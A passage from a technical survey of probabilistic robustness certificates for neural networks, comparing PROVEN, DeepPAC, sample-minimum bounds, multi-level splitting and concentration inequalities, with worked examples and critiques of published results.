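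In the seven-layer network, the centre value equals the full worst-case deduction, r‖a‖₁, at the worst-case radius of 0.00189, but it falls almost to zero when the radius is 11% larger. A user who accepted a 95% error rate would gain practically nothing over one who accepted 0.01%.

Such networks are probably far more robust than PROVEN can prove. In the Fast-Lin experiments described earlier, an attack on a four-layer MNIST network of the same size needed an average l∞ perturbation of 0.130 to change the label. At a tenth of that radius, PROVEN can prove that at most about 5% of random noise is harmless. This is consistent with Anderson and Sojoudi's criticism of the affine step. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, found that their own implementation of PROVEN settled 70% of cases on an MNIST network with two hidden layers but only 17% with ten.

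A better affine bound increases PROVEN's certified radius more than the worst-case radius. On the four-layer MNIST network, switching from Fast-Lin to CROWN raises the worst-case radius by 21%, from 0.00796 to 0.00962, but the 99.99% radius by 58%, from 0.00813 to 0.01288. The lower lines probably explain much of this difference. For first-layer neurons, CROWN's lower line touches the ReLU at the original input, while Fast-Lin's parallel line usually passes below it there. In the running example at r = 4, the centre value is 0 with CROWN and −0.375 with Fast-Lin.

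The largest gains come from small convolutional networks with smooth activation functions. For a two-layer MNIST network with arctan activations, the radius increases by a factor of 3.5, from 0.03747 to 0.13114, and it reaches 0.23028 at a 5% error rate. The cap is further away here, so the choice of error rate matters. More complex networks gain little. The radius increases by 4% for a residual MNIST network and by 1.7% for a seven-layer TinyImageNet network.

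The published set-up describes the noise as bounded by the worst-case radius, which is puzzling because the decision is already guaranteed to be safe within that radius. The gains are meaningful only if the noise grows with the radius under test, as it does in the theorem.

### Gaussian noise and the edge of the ball

If X is Gaussian with mean x₀ and covariance Σ, then L(X) is Gaussian too, and

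P(L(X) > 0) = Φ((a·x₀ + d)/√(aᵀΣa)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For independent pixels with standard deviation σ, the square root is σ‖a‖₂. At ε = 0.0001, the centre value must therefore be at least 3.72σ‖a‖₂. Known correlations between pixels enter through Σ and cause no difficulty for this formula.

The formula is exact for L, but L is guaranteed to lie below the margin only inside the perturbation set, and Gaussian noise can fall outside any bounded set. Weng and colleagues therefore limit σ to a third of the radius so that 99.7% of the distribution lies within the ball, but that figure is correct only for a single pixel. For 784 independent pixels, the probability that all of them stay within three standard deviations is 0.9973^784, or about 12%. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 0.02%.

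A valid certificate has to subtract the probability that the noise leaves the ball B:

P(m(X) > 0) ≥ P(L(X) > 0) − P(X ∉ B).

With r = 3σ and independent noise in each pixel, the second term is 88% for MNIST, so a reported 99.99% becomes about 12%, and a reported 75% gives no guarantee. To keep 99.99% of the noise inside the ball, r must be about 5.3σ for MNIST and 5.5σ for CIFAR-10. These values come from summing the probabilities that each pixel's noise exceeds r, so they also suffice when the noise is correlated across pixels.

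The ICML version keeps the preprint's three-sigma rule. It states the Gaussian result with an approximation sign and has no term for noise outside the ball. The experiments limit σ to a third of the worst-case radius, and it is unclear whether σ grows with the radius under test. Interpolating between the reported radii for two of the networks suggests that σ was a third of whatever noise radius the bounded experiments used. If that noise radius grew during the search, as those experiments require, the Gaussian certificates are invalid as stated. If it stayed at the worst-case radius, larger balls contain more of the noise, but the certificate covers only a σ of a third of the worst-case radius.

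This affects the largest gains in Weng and colleagues' conference slides, 5.4 times for standard networks and 7 times for adversarially trained ones, because both come from the Gaussian experiments. The gains of 1.8 and 3.5 times in the paper's abstract come from bounded noise, which stays within the ball.

PROVEN keeps an advantage after the correction, but at lower noise levels. For the two-layer convolutional MNIST network with ReLUs, the reported 99.99% radius of 0.06975 corresponds to σ = 0.0233 under the three-sigma rule. If we allow half of the error budget for noise outside the ball and half for the affine bound, interpolating between the reported radii gives a certified σ of about 0.013. This is about 50% larger than the σ of 0.0086 allowed by a purely worst-case method, which would need a ball of radius 0.04565 to contain 99.99% of the noise.

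The missing term was available when PROVEN first appeared. In *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) treat networks that take a Gaussian random vector as an additional input. They bound the probability of failure by the Gaussian tail of an affine function plus the probability that the vector falls outside a box. A larger box reduces the second term but widens the neurons' intervals and loosens the affine bound, so they adjust the box and the affine bound together by gradient descent. Weng and colleagues cite this work and note that its source of randomness and type of network differ from theirs, but they do not adopt the extra term. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) also accounts separately for the probability that noise falls outside a box, and certifies only error rates above that probability.

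*Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) applies CROWN without the ball to a network that serves as a statistical test, with Gaussian noise in its input. The limits on each neuron come from affine functions of this input, which are also Gaussian, so the basic method sets each limit 4.47 standard deviations from its function's mean. The network has 3,200 units that need such limits, and the chance that any limit fails is at most 0.025. The affine bound on the output adds at most another 0.025 to the chance of failure, so the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability.

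This reduces the relaxation slack as well as the deduction. For 784 independent pixels, a ball that contains all but 0.025 of the noise has a radius of about 4.2σ. A first-layer neuron with equal weights then has an interval of half-width 4.2σ‖w‖₁, or about 117σ‖w‖₂. The neuron's own Gaussian limits give a half-width of 4.47σ‖w‖₂, which is 26 times narrower. Far fewer neurons are then unstable, and those that are still unstable have smaller triangles. In a sharper version of the method, only the limits that the final bound uses count toward the error budget.

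## Learning an affine approximation from samples

PROVEN relaxes each neuron separately, which loosens its bounds and limits what it can certify. Fitting an affine function to the network's sampled outputs avoids this looseness because the fit needs no information about individual neurons. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, used this approach in DeepPAC, the sampling tool that Anderson and Sojoudi criticise. The fitted function can exceed the margin at unsampled points, even after an error allowance is subtracted from it, so the certificate is only probabilistic.

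### The fit and the check

DeepPAC draws K inputs x₁, …, x_K uniformly from the perturbation set and computes the margin at each. For one rival class, a linear program then finds the weights a and the constant d that give the smallest λ such that

|a·xⱼ + d − m(xⱼ)| ≤ λ for every sample xⱼ.

The number λ is therefore the largest error of the fit on the samples. The function a·x + d − λ takes the place of the affine lower bound, and DeepPAC computes its minimum over the perturbation set. For l∞ perturbations, the decision passes if

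a·x₀ + d − r‖a‖₁ − λ > 0.

Li and colleagues write this condition with the opposite sign, because they subtract the predicted class's score from the rival's. If the check fails, the corner where the fit is lowest is a likely adversarial input. Running the network on it shows whether the label changes.

On the running example, m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x), the learned approximation gives a much better bound than CROWN at large radii. With many samples at r = 3, the fit approaches 1.625 + x/4, with λ = 0.375. Its lowest value is 0.875, at x = −3, and subtracting λ gives a bound of 0.5, compared with −1 for CROWN. For any r above 1, the same calculation gives 2/(1 + r), which is always positive.

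The linear program controls the error only at the samples. To cover the rest of the noise, Li and colleagues use the scenario approach, a method from robust control that replaces infinitely many constraints with the same constraints on enough random samples. For a convex problem, the number of samples it requires grows with the number of variables. With D inputs and k classes, each of the k − 1 margins needs D weights and a constant, and λ adds one more variable. The requirement is

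K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + (D + 1)(k − 1) + 1).

With this many samples, the error of the fit is at most λ for all but a fraction ε of the noise, with confidence 1 − δ. The number of samples required does not depend on the size of the network.

Li and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and two classes, with x₀ = (0, 0) and r = 1. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula requires 2,182 samples. With the sign reversed to match the margin, the linear program gives

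m(x) ≈ 22.405 − 2.800x₁ + 9.095x₂, with λ = 9.821.

The fitted margin is lowest at the corner (1, −1), where it equals 10.510. Subtracting the error allowance λ, which is 93% of that value, leaves 0.689, so the network narrowly passes.

### Scaling to images

At the same ε and δ, MNIST would need about 1.4 million samples and CIFAR-10 about 5.5 million. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, would need about 30 billion at 224 × 224 pixels. Solving the linear program also takes a lot of memory. Even at ε = 0.4, a tolerance far too high to be useful, the program for MNIST has 7,065 variables and more than 630,000 constraints, and Li and colleagues ran out of memory at 10 GB.

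DeepPAC therefore fits each rival class separately, which replaces one large linear program with k − 1 smaller ones. The error probabilities of the separate fits add up, which weakens the joint guarantee. To restore it, DeepPAC draws fresh samples, keeps the fitted functions fixed and recomputes only λ. This step has a single variable, so it needs (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1) samples, or 1,582 in this case, for any number of inputs and classes. The guarantee then holds however DeepPAC found the functions, although a poor fit makes λ larger.

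DeepPAC also refines only the largest weights. It first fits all the weights roughly to an initial sample, by linear programming or least squares, then freezes the smaller ones and refines the rest using new samples. The MNIST experiments used 2,000 samples for the rough fit and 8,000 for the refinement. By the formula, 8,000 samples are enough to refine 32 coefficients per margin.

On ImageNet even the rough fit is too large, so DeepPAC starts with a grid of 32 × 32 blocks and gives all the pixels in a block the same weight for each colour. It then splits each of the most important quarter of the blocks into four and fits again, for six rounds of 20,000 samples each. It fits only one function for all 1,000 classes, the margin over the strongest rival class. This saves time, but the strongest rival can change from one input to the next, which makes the margin less linear and the fit worse.

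### What the certificate guarantees

Li and colleagues call a network that passes the check PAC-model robust, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". If a network passes, then with confidence 1 − δ, m(X) > 0 with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds because the margin is at least a·x + d − λ for all but a fraction ε of the noise, and this function is positive everywhere in the perturbation set.

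The certificate does not exclude adversarial inputs, because the error can exceed λ on a fraction ε of the perturbation set, and the predicted label may change there. The theorem also does not bound the error at the corner where DeepPAC checks the fit. With 784 inputs of equal weight, the fit's value at that corner is about 48 standard deviations below its average under uniform noise. Random samples almost never come close to such a corner, so the value there is an extrapolation.

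DeepPAC's check is stricter than a bound on the probability of error, because a margin can be positive for 99% of the noise while the fit minus λ is negative at some corner. It is stricter because DeepPAC tests only the affine function with the smallest λ it can find. The definition of PAC-model robustness requires only that some affine function pass with some λ, and that function can be a constant. Suppose the margin is at least t > 0 for a fraction 1 − ε of the noise and never exceeds M. The constant (M + t)/2 with λ = (M − t)/2 then satisfies the definition, since subtracting λ leaves t. Apart from borderline cases, the definition therefore requires no more than the bound on the probability of error.

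### Comparison with ERAN, PGD and PROVERO

Li and colleagues measured the largest radius that DeepPAC could certify on 12 MNIST networks and compared it with the results of three other tools:

- ERAN, a verifier based on affine bounds like DeepPoly's, gives a proven lower limit on the distance to the nearest misclassified input.
- PGD, a gradient-based attack, gives an upper limit on that distance.
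- PROVERO tests statistically whether the probability of error is at most ε, without fitting a function.

DeepPAC's radii mostly fell between ERAN's and PGD's. PROVERO's radii were far larger than any other tool's and usually exceeded 100 of the 255 colour levels, although PGD found adversarial inputs at much smaller radii. DeepPAC and PROVERO both used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001.

The pattern was similar for 100 images on three CIFAR-10 networks, at radii from 2 to 8 colour levels. ERAN certified hardly any images at radii of 4 levels or more. DeepPAC certified more, but never more than the number that withstood PGD attacks. PROVERO certified more images than withstood the attacks, and the share it certified barely changed with the radius.

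These results suggest that DeepPAC estimates the adversarial radius fairly well. However, a radius between ERAN's and PGD's can still be larger than the distance to the nearest misclassified input, so the results do not prove that DeepPAC's radii are safe against an attacker. They also do not show that PROVERO is wrong, because PROVERO tests only random noise.

DeepPAC's radii also depend very little on the tolerated error rate. In tests of three large CIFAR-10 networks on five images, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 changed the certified radius by at most one colour level. Li and colleagues interpret this as the affine fit having converged. It also means that a user who accepts a tenfold higher error rate gains almost no radius. The initial sample size had a larger effect, and cutting it from 20,000 to 5,000 lowered some radii by two or three levels.

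Because DeepPAC needs only a network's outputs, it can handle networks too large for ERAN. Li and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks with about 25 million parameters each, both trained to resist attacks, at a radius of 4 colour levels. With ten classes, DeepPAC certified 30 of 50 images on one network and 29 on the other. It used 121,600 samples per image and took about half an hour. PROVERO had needed more than 700,000 samples per image on other ImageNet networks. PGD found an adversarial input for only one image per network, leaving about 20 images undecided on each. With all 1,000 classes, DeepPAC certified 10 and 6 images.

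DeepPAC can also be used on a commercial service. Li and colleagues, for example, tested Baidu's image recognition service by sending it random variations of a dandelion photograph, within 5 colour levels of the original. The robustness check failed. In this case, extrapolating to the corner where the fitted margin was lowest gave an adversarial image, for which the service's top label was "sky".

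### The dispute over affine fits

Anderson and Sojoudi compared DeepPAC with their own method, which uses the smallest margin among the samples as its bound. They tested both on a small classifier with two inputs and two classes, using ten original inputs, uniform noise, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. The average bounds were close at small radii, but at r = 0.4 DeepPAC's was negative while theirs was still positive. They attribute the difference to the affine function fitting poorly over a larger set.

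Li and colleagues had already criticised the rival method in Anderson and Sojoudi's earlier preprint. They say it fits a constant to the margin, and they consider constants "too weak" to describe how a network behaves.

With the same samples, DeepPAC's bound cannot exceed the smallest sampled margin. The fit minus λ is at most the margin at every sample, and the bound is the minimum of the fit minus λ over the whole perturbation set, which includes the samples. Anderson and Sojoudi's method therefore had to give the higher value, apart from chance differences between samples, and their experiment measures only the size of the difference.

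Whether a poor fit explains that difference depends on the number of inputs. In the earlier example of an affine margin with equal weights, the fit is perfect and λ is 0. Anderson and Sojoudi's method needs 251 samples at these settings. With two inputs, the lowest of the 251 sampled margins typically reflects more than 90% of the worst-case loss, so DeepPAC's check of the worst corner gives only a slightly lower value. Anderson and Sojoudi's explanation, a poor fit, is therefore plausible for this experiment.

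With 3,072 inputs, however, the lowest of 25,000 sampled margins falls by only about 4% as much as the margin at the worst corner. DeepPAC subtracts the full worst-case drop, so its certified radius is more than 20 times smaller even though its affine fit is perfect. For images, much of the difference can come from checking the worst corner, whether or not the margin is nonlinear.

Li and colleagues want a certified radius close to the distance to the nearest adversarial input, so they regard PROVERO's large radii as inaccurate. Anderson and Sojoudi want the largest radius at which the risk is tolerable and say they do not aim to assess adversarial robustness, so they regard DeepPAC's smaller radii as too conservative. DeepPAC's theorem proves only a limit on risk, and its radii are smaller than necessary for that purpose. The support for using them to estimate the adversarial radius comes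 from experiments.

### Later methods

*TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies DeepPAC's approach to models that predict where pedestrians will walk. It fits an affine function to the average distance between the predicted and actual paths as past positions vary by up to 3 centimetres in each coordinate. A prediction counts as robust if this distance stays below one metre. Each pedestrian contributes only 16 inputs, far fewer than an image has. Many of these models can give different predictions for the same input, so ε covers this randomness as well as the noise.

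The method returns "yes", "no" or "unknown". PGD attacks on two of the four models found no counterexample to any "yes", but they found none in the "unknown" cases either, which suggests that the check is conservative. On average, the proven limit was 0.20 to 0.38 metres above the largest distance in the samples, depending on the model, which is a substantial part of the one-metre allowance. Zhang and colleagues note that a counterexample would not contradict a "yes", because the guarantee allows errors with probability up to ε.

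Other methods replace the affine function with a more flexible one. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) covers networks that label every pixel of an image. It builds on a method that trains a small ReLU network to approximate the large one, bounds the small network's outputs, and widens these bounds by an error margin estimated from samples. If the approximation is poor, the final bounds are valid but loose, so the paper proposes a different substitute for the large network.

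*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) uses polynomials to approximate properties of Markov decision processes, which are models of sequential decisions under uncertainty. A polynomial can represent curvature that an affine function can't, but it needs many more coefficients. A quadratic function of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million coefficients.

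In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) test whether noise makes YOLO, a family of object detectors, miss an object. They do not fit a function of the input. The images have about 1.2 million input values, and the team, which includes DeepPAC co-author Lijun Zhang, estimates that DeepPAC would need more than 100 million samples and linear programs with more than 10¹² variables. That sample count is roughly what the formula requires to fit every weight for a single output at ε = 0.02. Recomputing only λ on fresh samples would avoid this requirement, but DeepPAC would still have to find a useful fit with over a million weights per output.

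Liu and colleagues instead draw a box around the network's output for the original image. They estimate the box's proportions from 30,000 samples, then use 5,000 more to choose a single number that scales the whole box. Only this scaling factor enters the theorem, so the required sample size does not depend on the number of inputs or outputs. Another 2,000 samples help remove parts of the box that the network's output almost never reaches. These 37,000 samples are enough to guarantee, with 98% confidence, that the detector finds the object with probability at least 98%. The box stays the same for every noisy input, so it is close to the constant model that Li and colleagues called too weak.

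In tests at radii of one and two colour levels, at least 98.6% of the detections the method certified withstood a million random perturbations. Liu and colleagues judge how tight their bounds are by how close the bounds come to the results of a PGD attack, even though their guarantee covers only random noise.

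## Bounding the margin directly from samples

DeepPAC loses part of its certified radius because it minimises a fitted affine function over the whole perturbation set. Anderson and Sojoudi instead draw N noisy inputs, compute the margin at each, and use the smallest as their bound. This bound uses no affine function, so it does not loosen as neurons become unstable.

### The smallest sampled margin

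Let v be the probabilistic robustness level, the largest value that the margin reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − ε. A noisy input has a margin above v with probability at most 1 − ε, because otherwise some higher value would also meet the definition. The smallest of N independent margins is above v only if all N are, which happens with probability at most

(1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN).

The smallest margin is therefore a valid lower bound on v with confidence 1 − δ once N reaches (1/ε)ln(1/δ). For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, this takes 11,513 samples.

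Anderson and Sojoudi ask for more than twice as many. They look for the largest value that no sampled margin falls below, and treat this as a problem for the scenario approach. The general theorem they use requires (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p) samples for a convex problem with p unknowns. Here the only unknown is the bound itself, so

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1) = 2,000 × 12.513, or 25,026 samples.

With that many samples, the chance of a false bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹, far below 10⁻⁵. In their earlier preprint, Anderson and Sojoudi search for the certified radius by bisection, drawing fresh samples at each radius. Each test could produce a false certificate, so ten tests could raise the overall risk tenfold, to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is still far below 10⁻⁵.

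Neither formula contains the network's depth, width or number of inputs. For any network, each sample contributes a single number, which is at or below v with probability at least ε. Larger networks still take longer to run. On a laptop, 25,026 samples took about half a second for networks with 20 neurons per layer and 1.8 seconds for one with three layers of 1,024 neurons.

In the running example, m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x), a third of the noise at the large radius r = 3 falls where the margin equals its minimum of 1, so the smallest sampled margin is almost certainly 1. At this radius, CROWN's affine bound is −1 and DeepPAC's is about 0.5.

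To cover several rival classes, Anderson and Sojoudi divide ε and δ among them and sample separately for each. With nine rivals, this takes about 265,000 samples per rival, or 2.4 million in total. If we instead record the lowest of the nine margins at each sample and apply the theorem to that number, we again need only 25,026 samples. The experiments below test one randomly chosen rival per image, so their radii do not certify the classification against all rivals.

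The smallest sampled margin is a special case of a broader method that encloses the network's outputs in a set. In *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) choose the set that balances a small size against a high worst margin. Minimising size alone can make certification fail even when every output is safe. In one of their examples, the outputs fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and an output is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5. Every output is safe, but the smallest circle around the triangle reaches down to −1, so it includes unsafe points. The smallest sampled margin avoids this problem because it depends only on the direction that affects safety.

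### Comparison with PROVEN

PROVEN applies the noise distribution to an affine lower bound, and its bound loosens much faster as the radius grows. The table shows the average bounds that Anderson and Sojoudi report for ten images on an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons. The noise is uniform and ε is 0.001. Each slope, calculated from these bounds, is the change in the bound per 0.01 of radius since the previous row.

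| Radius | PROVEN | Slope | Smallest sampled margin | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68.87 | | 36.86 | |
| 0.024 | 44.14 | −17.7 | 35.97 | −0.64 |
| 0.05 | −111.09 | −59.7 | 34.32 | −0.63 |
| 0.1 | −729.24 | −123.6 | 31.10 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | −6,872.3 | −153.6 | 6.89 | −0.61 |

The sampled bound falls at an almost constant rate as the radius grows. The slope of PROVEN's bound steepens almost ninefold and then begins to level off, as expected if neurons first become unstable and their slack then grows in proportion to the radius. At the largest radius, PROVEN's bound falls about 250 times as fast as the sampled one.

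The average bound can be positive even when some images fail certification. At r = 0.5, sampling certified eight of the ten images on this network. On a network with two layers of 20 neurons at ε = 0.25, the average bound at the same radius was 1.71, but sampling certified only half the images.

The same contrast appears for a tanh network and a CIFAR-10 network, but not for linear classifiers, where the affine step loses nothing.

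| Network | Radius | PROVEN | Smallest sampled margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, tanh, 4×[1024] | 0.005 | 7.81 | 19.01 |
| | 0.01 | −26.31 | 18.88 |
| | 0.1 | −4,493.02 | 16.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, 5×[2048] | 0.001 | 48.80 | 33.26 |
| | 0.003 | −91.20 | 33.12 |
| | 0.01 | −8,717.05 | 32.62 |
| Linear, 50 inputs | 0.01 | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| | 0.1 | 1.40 | 1.56 |
| | 0.5 | −1.06 | −0.29 |
| | 1 | −4.13 | −2.60 |

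On the CIFAR-10 network, PROVEN's bound is still steepening at r = 0.01, while the sampled bound has lost only 2% of its value. On the linear classifiers, the two bounds have the same sign at every radius tested.

The earlier preprint compares certified radii at ε = 0.001, again averaged over ten images for the MNIST networks.

| Network | CROWN, worst case | PROVEN | Sampling | Sampling ÷ PROVEN |
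|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[20] | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.350 | 7.2 |
| MNIST 3×[20] | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.351 | 9.2 |
| MNIST 2×[1024] | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.607 | 11.0 |
| MNIST 3×[1024] | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.645 | 18.3 |
| MNIST 4×[1024] | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.569 | 44.1 |
| Linear, 50 inputs | | 0.224 | 0.374 | 1.7 |
| Linear, 1,000 inputs | | 0.093 | 0.148 | 1.6 |

The linear rows show how much of PROVEN's looseness comes from Hoeffding's inequality alone. At this ε, the inequality deducts 3.72·r‖a‖₂ from the margin of a linear classifier with weights a. The lowest margin over 25,026 draws of uniform noise is typically only about 2.4·r‖a‖₂ below that margin, so Hoeffding's deduction is about 1.6 times as large. If the inequality is about equally loose on the four-layer network, it accounts for a factor of about 1.6 in the 44-fold difference, and the affine relaxation accounts for the remaining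 factor of about 28.

This is good evidence for Anderson and Sojoudi's claim that the affine step makes PROVEN loose at high noise levels. The results for deeper networks also support it. Going from two to four layers of 1,024 neurons reduces PROVEN's radius by three quarters but hardly changes the sampled radius.

### How much each gap contributes

The comparison with PROVEN combines the relaxation gap and the risk gap, because sampling avoids the relaxation and also tolerates errors. Two radii from the first section help separate the gaps on the 2×[20] network, where CROWN certifies a radius of 0.027 and the nearest misclassified input is about 0.07 away. At r = 0.1, sampling certified all ten images with ε = 0.001, and the preprint's bisection gives an average radius of 0.35.

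Removing the relaxation therefore increases the radius by a factor of about 2.6, and tolerating one error in a thousand increases it by a further factor of about five. These factors are approximate because the exact radius and the 0.35 come from separate experiments, which may have used different images and rival classes. For an affine margin with 784 equal weights, the factor from tolerating errors would be about 12.

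On this network, PROVEN's radius of 0.049 is smaller than the worst-case radius from an exact solver, even though PROVEN allows some errors and the exact solver allows none. The relaxation shrinks PROVEN's radius by more than allowing errors enlarges it.

### An inconsistency in the published bounds

At small radii, PROVEN's bounds on the ReLU networks are higher than the sampled ones. Anderson and Sojoudi conclude that PROVEN is tighter there, but it cannot be if both methods bound the same margins. On the 3×[1024] network at r = 0.01, the smallest margin among 101 draws averages 37.12, and the smallest among 25,026 draws averages 36.86. Taking about 250 times as many samples hardly lowers it, so nearly all the noisy margins must be close to 37. PROVEN's bound of 68.87 therefore cannot be a valid lower bound for the same images and rival classes.

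Possible causes include the random choice of rival classes for each image and a difference in how the two programs scale the margin. A smaller problem is that the 62.5% certification rate given for sampling in one case is impossible with ten images.

The table is therefore reliable for signs and trends but not for differences between the two columns at a given radius. A factor of two in scale would not change the radius at which PROVEN's bound becomes negative, and it could not explain slopes that differ by a factor of 28 at the smallest radii and 250 at the largest.

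### Risk that the minimum leaves unused

The smallest sampled margin is itself a cautious bound. In the running example at r = 1.1 and ε = 0.1, the probabilistic robustness level is 1.12, but the required 251 samples almost certainly include one to the left of −1, so the sampled bound is 1, the true minimum. In general, drawing more samples can lower the bound but never raise it.

To check their radii, Anderson and Sojoudi drew more than 48,000 further noisy inputs for each ReLU network. At the radii certified for ε = 0.25, the networks misclassified only 0.1% to 0.3% of these inputs. A user willing to accept a 25% error rate could have had a larger radius.

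Ignoring the six lowest samples recovers part of this loss. The seventh-smallest margin exceeds v only if at most six samples fall at or below v. With 25,026 samples and ε = 0.001, about 25 should fall there, and the chance of six or fewer is about 6 × 10⁻⁶. The seventh-smallest margin is therefore also a valid bound at δ = 0.00001, so the certificate can still hold when six samples are misclassified.

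This would matter for the linear classifiers at r = 0.5, where the sampled bound averages −0.29. The slopes in the published table are consistent with ε = 0.1 and 251 samples. Under a normal approximation, those values give a true level of about 0.95 and a seventh-smallest margin of about 0.4, and a margin of that size would certify the decision.

Anderson and Sojoudi also compare their method with Zakrzewski's 2004 method, which certifies a network if all (1/ε)ln(1/δ) − 1 samples are safe. Zakrzewski assumed that every failure probability was equally likely beforehand. The argument at the start of this section needs almost the same number of samples without that assumption. In the experiments, the two methods certified the same share of images in every case, but only the smallest margin shows how far a decision is from failing.

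### Limits of plain sampling

The certificate is valid only for the distribution that produced the samples. If the user can list q possible distributions, Anderson and Sojoudi run the method on each with δ/q in place of δ and keep the lowest result. With ten distributions, each run needs about 29,600 samples. The result does not cover distributions missing from the list. The samples must also be independent, which rules out using successive readings from a sensor whose errors persist over time or choosing samples where failure seems likely.

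The number of samples grows in proportion to 1/ε. At the laptop speed above, certifying the 3×[1024] network takes 1.8 seconds for ε = 10⁻³, half an hour for 10⁻⁶ and about three weeks for 10⁻⁹.

Anderson and Sojoudi make each sample faster to compute by running only the first few layers exactly and replacing the rest with affine bounds. For random networks with up to 25 layers, this cut sampling time by nearly a factor of 100 and loosened the bound only slightly at r = 0.1. However, the affine bounds reintroduce the relaxation gap and require valid pre-activation bounds for the layers they replace.

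Sampling is likely to miss rare failures. If a network misclassifies one noisy input in a million, 25,026 samples have only a 2.5% chance of including such an input. The certificate at ε = 0.001 is still correct, but it does not distinguish this network from one that never fails.

### Estimating rare failures

Multi-level splitting finds rare failures by approaching them in stages. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. Their algorithm works as follows:

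1. Draw 10,000 noisy inputs and find the level that a tenth of their margins fall to or below.
2. Keep that tenth and copy its members at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
3. Move each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its margin back above the level. The acceptance rule keeps the inputs distributed like the original noise, restricted to low margins.
4. Find the next level in the same way, and continue until the level reaches zero.

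Each full stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. If 30% of the inputs are misclassified after eight full stages, the estimate is 0.1⁸ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁹. A stage takes about ten million runs of the network, so estimating a probability of 10⁻³⁰ takes about 300 million runs, whereas plain sampling would need about 10³⁰ to expect one failure. If the estimate drops below a chosen cut-off, the algorithm stops and returns zero. Without the cut-off, it would never finish on a network that cannot fail.

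Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled its 500 properties, and 172 of them could fail. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws missed eight of the 172, while splitting found a counterexample to every one. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, and its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever plain sampling was feasible.

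Another experiment measured an MNIST network during training with Wong and Kolter's method, which uses worst-case bounds of the Fast-Lin kind. The training radius rose to 0.1. Splitting could estimate failure probabilities at radii of 0.2 and 0.3, with a cut-off of e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹). The worst-case method ran out of memory at those radii because its memory use grows with the number of unstable neurons.

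However, splitting produces an estimate and does not certify robustness. The estimate is unbiased only if the random steps explore the whole low-margin region at each stage, which a finite number of steps may not do. They could miss a small pocket of failures surrounded by high margins, for example. Webb and colleagues also warn against using the method where there is an effective adversary, because the failures that matter may have a probability below the cut-off, or even zero.

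Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turn splitting into a test with a stated error level. The test keeps a few noisy inputs, sometimes just two, and at each step replaces the one with the highest margin, which is the furthest from failure. With n inputs, each step lowers the logarithm of the remaining probability by 1/n on average. The exact distribution of the total is known, so one can calculate how many steps without a failure are enough to certify the network. To rule out a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ or more with 99% confidence, a test with two inputs needs 64 steps, and for 10⁻³⁰ it needs 167. Each replacement takes about 50 runs of the network, so 167 steps take only about 8,400 runs.

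The stated confidence assumes that each replacement is independent of the input it was copied from. Tit and colleagues prove that the error from this assumption shrinks exponentially with the number of random moves, but some error remains after 50 moves. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the one for the smallest of N independent margins, which holds exactly at a finite sample size.

In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), Tit, Furon and Rousset use the margin's gradient to steer the random moves towards failures. On a linear test problem with a failure probability of 10⁻¹², this was clearly more accurate than gradient-free methods for the same amount of computation. At 10⁻⁶, the advantage disappeared as the number of runs grew. They also note that rare-event methods tend to underestimate small probabilities, so a typical run makes the network look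 safer than it is.

Importance sampling, another way to reach rare failures, draws more noise where failures are likely and reweights the results. This requires knowing where the likely failures are. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) applies the method to an MNIST network and finds a huge number of separate points to cover, even with only two layers of 20 neurons. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose using a verifier's overapproximation to find the regions where failures could occur, then sampling there to correct for its looseness. Here, a loose relaxation wastes samples but does not by itself make the estimate pessimistic.

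### Concentration bounds on the margin

Concentration inequalities bound how far a random quantity is likely to stray from its average. PROVEN applies one of them, Hoeffding's inequality, to an affine function, but they also apply directly to the nonlinear margin. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* uses several of them to certify language models against random changes to a prompt, such as typing errors or a different layout.

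Its first theorem assumes that an output changes by at most K times the distance its input moves. For n independent inputs that each vary by up to r, McDiarmid's inequality then limits the change in the output, with probability 1 − ε, to

C + rK√(2n ln(2/ε)),

where C bounds the average change. If the distance is Euclidean, this is never better than a worst-case bound from the same assumption. No point in the perturbation set is further than r√n from the original, so the output can never change by more than rK√n. The theorem allows at least 1.18 times that for every ε.

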